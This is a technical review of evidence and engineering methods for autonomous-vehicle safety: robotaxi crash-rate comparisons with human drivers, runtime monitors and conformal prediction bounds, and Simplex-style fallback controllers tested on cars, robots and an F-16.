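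The company counts its own crashes from the reports that US law requires it to file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and official mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. This matters because human crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if geography, road types and operating conditions also match.

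In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared robotaxi crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies reported even light scrapes, while many human drivers never call the police about theirs. To make the reports comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars.

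| Source | Outcome | Robotaxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

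The 95% confidence interval for Teoh and colleagues' result runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo's figure for serious crashes is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. The true count may be higher, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

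Conclusions about subgroups with few crashes are much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found that robotaxis in Austin had a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. The robotaxi rate for collisions with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a rate much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later, larger dataset contains 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the benchmark rate.

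Both comparisons depend on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, and both involve judgement. For instance, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Almost half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without any better driving. Empty cars cannot explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because their airbags inflate too.

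It is hard to decide which human drivers a self-driving fleet should be compared with. A benchmark of all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a fleet can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Insurance data allow a partial check. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference.

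### What the miles can show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers on the same kinds of roads were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate that is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle involved. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance of having none.

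At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of crash reports, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died. A count of fatal crashes would include this one regardless of fault, as the other comparisons do. With one fatal crash, the upper 95% limit on the expected number is 4.7, below the human figure of six. With two, the limit is 6.3, above the human figure. A difference of one crash could therefore change whether the improvement is statistically significant, and the human figure is only a rough match for the places where Waymo now drives. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths and includes them with serious injuries.

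Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute for deaths if serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes have the same causes. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This method needs far fewer miles, but the sample includes only crashes that people had, so it excludes any that only software would cause.

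### Averages and patterned failures

Driving on public roads tests the real car, with its own camera and brakes, among real people and in whatever scenarios traffic produces, so no one has to list the hazards or estimate how often they occur. Large effects in mileage evidence are also hard to attribute to errors in the benchmark. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate, and no plausible benchmark error explains that difference.

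Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, objects that safety is much more than a net failure rate. In another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the discussion to which Ladkin contributed, he lists "risk hot-spots" that matter for public acceptance, including negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group of people to another. An average failure rate can easily hide such a hot-spot. Suppose a fault made the cars hit a child at one type of crossing once every 50 million miles. It would have added about five crashes to the 183 in Waymo's injury count, which could vary by 27 either way by chance alone. The reported reduction would still be about 82%, but anyone who read the five crash reports side by side would see the pattern.

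Crash reports reveal patterns. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and nearly all of the company's own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a routing error took a car onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car that swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's totals are consistent with this pattern, since injuries from front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections.

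*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the mix of crash types to study companies that do not publish their mileage. If one type of crash falls by a smaller percentage than crashes overall, it makes up a larger share of the crashes that remain. The mix therefore shows where a fleet is relatively weak, but not whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

Failures that affect many cars at once are harder to anticipate from these figures. The 3/p rule assumes that failures are independent, but cars that share software and a network connection can fail together. In February 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go announced that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. In early April, its cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

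## Detecting conditions the model was not trained for

Testing before release covers only the conditions that engineers thought of or that happened to arise in traffic. For other conditions, the car needs a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the system as it runs and raises an alarm when a stated requirement is not met. The monitor can't directly check the camera network's distance estimate because it doesn't have the true distance, so it has to measure something that tends to accompany errors.

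In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate the causes of such errors with a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also have failed to learn a common sign because of the way its developers trained it. Out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data, can flag the Chinese sign and the rare one. It is little help with the common sign, which resembles the training data.

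### Signals a monitor can use

The cheapest signal is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest softmax probability pᵢ is below a threshold. This probability depends only on how far one class outscores the others. If "car" scores 8 and "no car" scores 2, the probability of "car" is 99.8%, even if the image shows a car on a billboard. The monitor therefore misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

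Another signal is the distance from the training data in feature space. A network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The monitor compares the current vector z with those of the training images, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training vectors vary little. This signal misses errors on ordinary images and anything that the inner layers discard. For example, if the network never learned to tell a pale trailer from the sky, both produce similar vectors and the distance stays small.

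Engineers can look for signs of unfamiliar conditions by training several networks for the same task and measuring how much their outputs differ, or by comparing the camera with radar. In simulated driving, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that disagreement within a group of networks revealed most misbehaviours without false alarms. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues run different perception models side by side and use a voting program to exclude any model whose list of objects differs too much from the others'. Voting fails when the models share an error, which is likely if they were trained on the same images. With only two sources, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

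Physical consistency checks compare successive outputs. If the two cars' speeds differ by 2 m/s, the gap can change by only about 0.2 m between images, so a jump from 61 m to 75 m means that at least one estimate is wrong. The check needs no training data, but it does not catch a camera that reads every distance 10% too long, because the resulting sequence is still smooth and plausible. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies a related check to models that describe their intended manoeuvre in words, comparing the planned path with the description.

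Finally, a monitor can compare measured conditions such as speed, position and time of day with the limits of the operational design domain. Such checks are simple enough to verify, but they miss every error inside the domain and every condition that no sensor measures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for aircraft that land by camera. The domain excluded fog and rain, but their data did not record the weather, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

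### Setting a bound with conformal prediction

Most of these signals are numbers, and engineers have to decide how large is too large. Conformal prediction, which an earlier section used to bound perception errors, derives the limit from data. The engineers collect n calibration errors on images that they did not use for training, sort them by size and take the k-th smallest as the bound, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

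and α is the miss rate they will accept. With 999 calibration errors and a miss rate of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 2.4 m, the next distance estimate will be within 2.4 m of the truth with a probability of at least 99%.

If the next error and the 999 old ones all come from the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its chance of being among the 990 smallest is 99%. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the bound is wide if the network is poor.

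The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If the errors are independent, a bound from a single set of 999 has a true miss rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% in nine cases out of ten.

Engineers can use the same rule to set an alarm threshold. If they apply it to monitor scores from normal operation, at most a share α of new normal cases will trigger an alarm. This guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor detects, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

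### Where the guarantee stops

The argument about ranks assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. This fails if the season changes, and more than 1% of the new errors may then exceed the bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot, lists other causes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. Successive measurements also resemble one another, so they are not exchangeable even in constant conditions.

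The system's own response can also shift the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins change how the controllers behave, which changes future errors and may invalidate the guarantee. In the running example, a wider bound makes the car follow at a greater distance, where the camera may be less accurate.

A small shift in conditions reduces coverage, the probability that the bound holds, by a limited amount. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its method that coverage is still at least 1 − α − ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If 5% of future images show fog and no calibration image did, coverage could fall from 99% to about 94%. Engineers can widen the bound in advance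 to allow for a limited shift, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes, but they have to assume how large the shift will be.

In the fog example, nearly all the additional misses occur in fog. Average coverage can hide such a concentration even without a distribution shift. Suppose low sun affects 1% of images and the bound fails in half of them. If it fails in only 0.5% of the others, overall coverage is still 99%, but coverage for a commuter driving east at sunrise is about 50%. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun, as Geng and colleagues did for different regions of the state space, but only if they have identified it as a separate condition.

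Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the bound during operation. After each estimate, the program updates the miss rate it uses in the quantile rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With the 999 calibration errors and γ = 0.005, one miss moves the bound from the 990th to the 995th smallest error. A second miss in a row leaves no finite bound, and the car has to treat the distance as unknown for the next 1.8 s.

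This method restores a guarantee on the average miss rate over time without assuming exchangeability. Over an hour at 10 images a second, it guarantees a miss rate of at most about 1.6% in any weather. But the misses can still cluster at the start of each dangerous scene, because the method widens the bound only after a miss. It also needs the true distance soon after each estimate, so the car would need a second, more accurate sensor.

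### The arithmetic of false alarms

A car that processes 10 camera frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If the camera network made one dangerous error in 100 hours, the monitor would raise 36,000 false alarms for every such error. Neither a driver nor an automatic brake could respond sensibly to so many.

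The monitor can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for alarms in three consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent across frames, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about one false alarm every 28 hours. Waiting for the third alarm adds a delay of 0.2 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m.

But false alarms tend to come in runs, as the camera network's misses do. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 alarms then form about 36 runs averaging ten frames each. Because 81% of these runs last at least three frames, the monitor still raises 29 false alarms an hour, about 800 times as many as it would if false alarms were independent.

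Calibrating on whole runs of the system avoids the problem of correlation between frames, because each run counts once. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets the threshold for a robot's failure detector so that at most a share α of successful runs contain an alarm. If a run is an hour's drive and α is 1%, at most one successful hour in a hundred contains a false alarm. Calibration then takes at least 99 hours of driving without a failure, and the hours must be exchangeable.

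### Tests on driving, robot and flight data

Many evaluations only test whether a monitor can separate two datasets. For example, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that methods using features from large general-purpose vision models detected distribution shifts better than other methods. This result does not show whether the alarms coincide with driving errors.

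Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this connection by running VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, on 5,119 recorded frames. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 m on average from the human driver's path or introduced a collision, and 31% failed. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

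Distance from the training data in feature space scored only 0.50 to 0.53. A small network trained on examples of failure scored 0.90, although it received only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the planner's internal features did not raise its score. For a different network, which maps lanes, distance in feature space scored 0.64 to 0.73, and a monitor trained on that network's outputs scored 0.83.

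A high AUROC can also be misleading. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a heading more than 10° off, the driving command alone scored 0.80 because heading errors occur mostly in turns, which the monitor had learned to recognise. On sharply curved paths, where these errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

*SAFE* (2025) compared signals for detecting robot-arm failures in simulation, on tasks left out of the monitors' training. The AUROC, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0.54 to 0.62 for the model's confidence, 0.62 to 0.71 for disagreement among ten sampled actions, 0.58 to 0.74 for distance in feature space, and 0.77 to 0.78 for detectors trained on successful and failed runs. The best distance measure had scored 0.81 on familiar tasks, so it was less accurate on new ones.

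A warning must also come early enough. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, ran three driving networks on 220 simulated routes and trained a monitor on each network's internal features. On the 44 test routes, the monitors warned of 50% to 73% of failures, such as collisions and red-light violations. Their false-alarm rate was 5% per frame, or 3,600 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

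Liang and colleagues counted only warnings in the last 2 s before a failure. For the failures the monitors caught, the warnings came about 1.4 to 1.7 s ahead on average. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.9 s to stop, so braking would often reduce the impact without preventing it. These results also depend on thresholds chosen on the test routes. With a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor for one of the networks caught 44% of failures, while a simpler check on the consistency of successive plans and controls caught 60%.

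Drones in open space can get much longer warnings. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) monitored simulated drones for erratic heading commands, averaging over four overlapping 5 s windows to suppress brief peaks. On average, the first alarm came 42 to 50 s before the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle.

The monitor's weakness was that erratic commands did not reliably indicate danger. In the larger of two sets of flights, which people had labelled by hand, 11% of unsafe flights showed no erratic behaviour, and 26% of erratic flights ended safely. In the smaller set, the figures were 36% and 50%. Even a perfect detector of erratic commands would therefore miss some unsafe flights and raise false alarms on some safe ones. The actual monitor caught 87% of unsafe flights in the larger set and 52% in the smaller one.

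Few studies measure how many failures a monitor prevents, which also depends on what the system does after an alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added a runtime safety layer to three driving networks and tested them on *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated benchmark that pairs familiar routes with altered ones. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared, and driving scores improved most on the altered routes. Some cars avoided a collision but then remained stopped because the software found no acceptable way to continue. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback had already activated in all 30 unsuccessful runs that the researchers analysed, so better detection alone would not have prevented those failures.

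### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

An unfamiliar input, meaning one that differs from the training data, is dangerous only if the system's response to it can lead to harm. For example, a car ahead with a strange paint pattern is unfamiliar but harmless if the distance estimate stays accurate.

Dario and colleagues' aircraft study shows how much the difference matters. Their network, which finds the runway in an image, made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They tried three monitors: the position and attitude check, a check that brightness and three other image statistics were within their usual range, and a check of the network's internal features. The table is derived from their results.

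| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The image statistics were hardly better than chance, since rejecting 19% of the images at random would catch about 19% of the errors. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, three quarters of which the network had handled correctly. In heavy simulated fog, the image statistics caught 96% of the errors but rejected 95% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for rare conditions, but they conclude that such monitors reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

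A driving model can also fail at familiar sites, nearly as often as at new ones. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) placed obstacles in front of a simulated car and compared each scene with an identical one without the obstacle. The model's planned path ran into the obstacle at 58% of familiar sites and 65% of new ones, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Some hazards arise only from a combination of objects. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a walking robot for which a person and a ladder are each safe, but a person on a ladder is a hazard. They had a language model list possible hazards in advance, then measured how closely descriptions of the surroundings resembled each one. On data from a robot in a room under construction, the best version had a balanced accuracy (the average of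 its accuracy on dangerous and on safe descriptions) of 0.90, compared with at most 0.63 for measuring similarity to the single label "safe". The method depends on the language model listing the relevant kind of hazard.

For a requirement such as the gap rule, a monitor can calculate whether an error could lead to a violation. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes a monitor that computes the lowest robustness value ρ consistent with the conformal bounds and triggers a safety override if it is negative. In the running example, with exact speed measurements and an error bound of 2.4 m, a car at 30 m/s that measures a gap of 61 m has at least 61 − 2.4 − 52 = 6.6 m to spare, so the monitor raises no alarm even if the image looks odd. At a measured gap of 54 m, the worst case is −0.4 m, which triggers an alarm however ordinary the image looks. An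 unfamiliar image still matters, because the 2.4 m bound may not apply to it.

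## Runtime assurance with a trusted fallback

A monitor's alarm helps only if the car then does something safe. In runtime assurance, a monitor can limit or replace an untrusted controller. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

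Simplex has four parts. A high-performance controller, such as the trained network in the running example, normally drives the car, and nobody needs to trust it. A safe controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks the car's state at regular intervals, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the brakes and accelerator.

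### The switching rule

The safe controller cannot rescue the car from every state. The recoverable set R contains the states from which it can keep the car safe from then on. At each check, the learned controller keeps control only if

every state the car could reach before the next check lies in R

If a check passes, the car will still be in R at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between. If that next check fails, the safe controller takes over from a state it can handle. Testing only the current state would not be enough, because one bad command could move a car from just inside R to outside it before the next check.

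The monitor can account for every command the learned controller might give, or it can predict the outcome of only the command the controller proposes. The second approach restricts the controller less, since most proposals are harmless, but the prediction has to finish before the command is due.

### When the car must brake

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. If half a second passes between the switch and the start of braking, the car travels another 15 m, so the fallback must act by 90 m. In general, a distance d and speed v are recoverable if

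d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12

Because the car keeps moving between checks, the monitor has to switch slightly earlier. With a check every 0.1 s and a learned controller that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car could be 3 m closer and 0.2 m/s faster at the next check. It would then need 91 m to stop, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at about 94 m.

Now suppose the sensor can read 10 m too long. If the fallback acts at a measured distance of 90 m, the obstacle may really be 80 m away. After the half-second delay, 65 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s (about 39 km/h). Designers can prevent this by having the fallback act at a measured 100 m. If the sensor can also read 10 m short, the fallback will sometimes act when the obstacle is 110 m away, which is 20 m sooner than necessary.

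The required distance also depends on the road and on what is ahead. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the fallback needs 127.5 m. Behind a moving car it needs much less, because the car ahead also needs distance to stop. If both cars drive at 30 m/s and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs 90 − 30²/(2 × 8) = 34 m. A monitor that cannot distinguish a moving car from a stopped one must require 90 m, and would interrupt a car that is correctly following at 52 m.

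### Correcting the command

Switching removes the learned controller entirely, even if its command was only slightly wrong. A safety filter, sometimes called a shield, instead changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the states the filter must stay within and negative in unsafe ones. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the condition that a command u must meet in state x:

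∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state changes under the command, so the first term is the rate of change of h. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero, and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 stays there. If the learned controller proposes u_L, the filter chooses the u that

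minimises ‖u − u_L‖², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the actuators

For the stationary obstacle, h can be the distance the car has to spare, d − 0.5v − v²/12. With α(h) = h and a speed of 30 m/s, the condition on the acceleration command a becomes

a ≤ (h − 30)/5.5

At 120 m from the obstacle, h is 30, so the filter allows no acceleration. At the same speed, it requires braking of at least 2.7 m/s² at 105 m and at least 5.5 m/s² at 90 m. If the learned controller is already braking at 4 m/s² at 105 m, the filter does not change the command. A switch would do nothing until about 94 m and then brake at the full 6 m/s². *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) adds a factor that phases out the constraint with distance from the boundary, so the filter does not interfere when danger is distant.

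*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters. The minimisation may have no solution. On the wet road, for example, no available command satisfies the condition at 90 m, because the car would have to brake at 5.5 m/s² and can brake at only 4 m/s². Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is an open problem. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can also turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the control jerky and wears out actuators. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small computers because its monitor only has to test whether a state is in a set.

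### Tests on a pendulum and two robots

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex for two machines. One is a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. Its learned controller is a network with 769 parameters, and its fallback is a conventional linear controller. The monitor uses the angles and their rates of change to compute xᵀPx, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. After a hard push, the network began to lose control of the pendulum, and the fallback took over and recovered it.

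The network and the safe controller share one chip, but a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts) keeps a crash or an intruder on the network's side from reaching the safe controller. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network's command arrives late. Late commands are a realistic worry, since the slowest of 10,000 measured commands took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

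However, the monitor checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments, but the pendulum's stability is not strictly guaranteed.

The other machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its fallback caps the speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s closer in, and stops the rover if it gets closer still. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the caps limited the rover's speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision. The researchers tuned the zones by experiment and report individual runs, so the results show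 that the design can work but do not give a failure rate.

Jäger and colleagues measured how much the guarantee depends on the model of the machine. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. They first ran 4,000 simulations in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. These simulations used the same equations that were used to calculate the recoverable sets, and predicting one step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit every time. They then injected faults into the real robot as it followed circular paths, using three fallback designs and three curvatures, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted.

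| Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay, so the real robot left the recoverable set while it was still inside according to the model. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which compensates for the error. But the researchers found the necessary look-ahead by trial, so the guarantee for the real robot depends on tests. The monitor took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst out of a control period of 50 ms. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, a trained network drove the robot around an urban track three times without straying more than 0.41 m.

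### Flight tests on an F-16

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, for instance, rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin to any limit during the simulated turn, or at its end, serves as h. The software then blends two commands:

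command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how close the system gets to a limit before the backup has a noticeable effect. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to fly through altitude limits and the edge of a permitted area, and the aircraft stayed within those limits every time. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators respond in a more complicated way than the simple model assumes. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce this but leave the pilot less control. The method does not depend on who or what gives the commands, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

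A safety buffer can compensate for a small modelling error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot whose barrier value briefly became negative near a pedestrian because of model error and sensor noise. The robot did not collide because the barrier included a buffer distance, but it did collide under two other filters in the same scenario. According to the paper, a single scenario is a demonstration and cannot serve as a statistical comparison.

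### Checking a learned barrier function during operation

Researchers can also train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as the barrier function. The certificate may be wrong, so its conditions need checking too. Henzinger and colleagues checked such certificates for a simulated satellite approaching another. A verifier that covered all states in advance took 50 s for a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons, but did not finish within two hours for one with eight layers of 16. Their runtime monitor checks only the region the satellite could enter within a chosen time. It took less than 16 ms per step on average, within the control interval of 100 ms.

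A warning must come early enough for the fallback to act. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs T seconds, each check must finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + T seconds. In the braking example, the fallback needs 0.5 s to start and 5 s to stop the car. With observations every 0.1 s, each check must cover the next 5.7 s.

The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 s ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 s ahead, using a certificate that the verifier had already shown to be faulty. A warning means the certificate may fail somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these runs may have been harmless. The check also takes longer near the edge of the certified region, where the fallback may have little time left. The monitor still predicts the satellite's motion from a model, so it shares the weakness seen with the path-following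 robot.

### Monitors that share the perception they guard

A monitor that takes its distances from the camera network puts that network back in the trusted core. If the network misses an obstacle, an extra 10 m of margin does not help, because the monitor has no distance to apply the margin to.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a version of this objection. If the learned obstacle detector and the safety layer both depend on the same processing stage, a fault in that stage can defeat both. Their safety layer therefore uses a conventional algorithm on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The distance within which detection is certain limits the speed at which the fallback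 can guarantee a stop. If the smallest relevant obstacle is certain to be detected only within 60 m, the braking formula gives a maximum speed of 24 m/s.

In simulation, the researchers made the learned controller ignore an obstacle in its lane. The car collided in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. The layer's guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car and that no sensor fails.

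Two copies of the same network would not give this protection. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. Diversity has limits, since heavy fog can degrade both a camera and a LiDAR.

Errors of limited size are easier to handle. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones with unreliable satellite navigation, describes barrier functions that require safety in the worst state consistent with the measurements. Braking at a measured 100 m instead of 90 m applies the same idea, but it protects the car only while the measurement error stays within the assumed bound.

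### When stopping is unsafe

A fallback that only brakes assumes that a stopped car is safe. This may be false on a freeway, as shown by the crash after a Waymo car stopped in the right-hand lane. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) defines a fallback more generally. A system's designers must choose a backup set, which consists of safe states where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car on a freeway, this set might be "stationary on the hard shoulder". Each candidate plan follows the normal route until a switch time, then follows a backup trajectory.

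That makes the fallback harder to verify. To reach the shoulder, the safe controller has to steer, find the edge of the road and avoid vehicles alongside, so it needs much of the perception that Simplex was supposed to keep out of the trusted part. A compromise is to have several fallbacks and stop in the lane only if the better ones are unavailable. But each fallback needs its own recoverable set, and the monitor has to choose between them correctly.

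A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* therefore adds mission requirements to the safe set. The car must visit certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would violate a safety or mission requirement. The researchers injected faulty route commands into 108 simulated drives per method. About 44% of missions succeeded both without protection and with a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, 73% succeeded.

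The improvement came from prediction. A monitor that checked the same mission rules against only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but its success rate was still 44% because it usually acted too late. The fallback in these tests only slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which keeps a car safe but may not get it to a checkpoint it missed.

### Repeated switching

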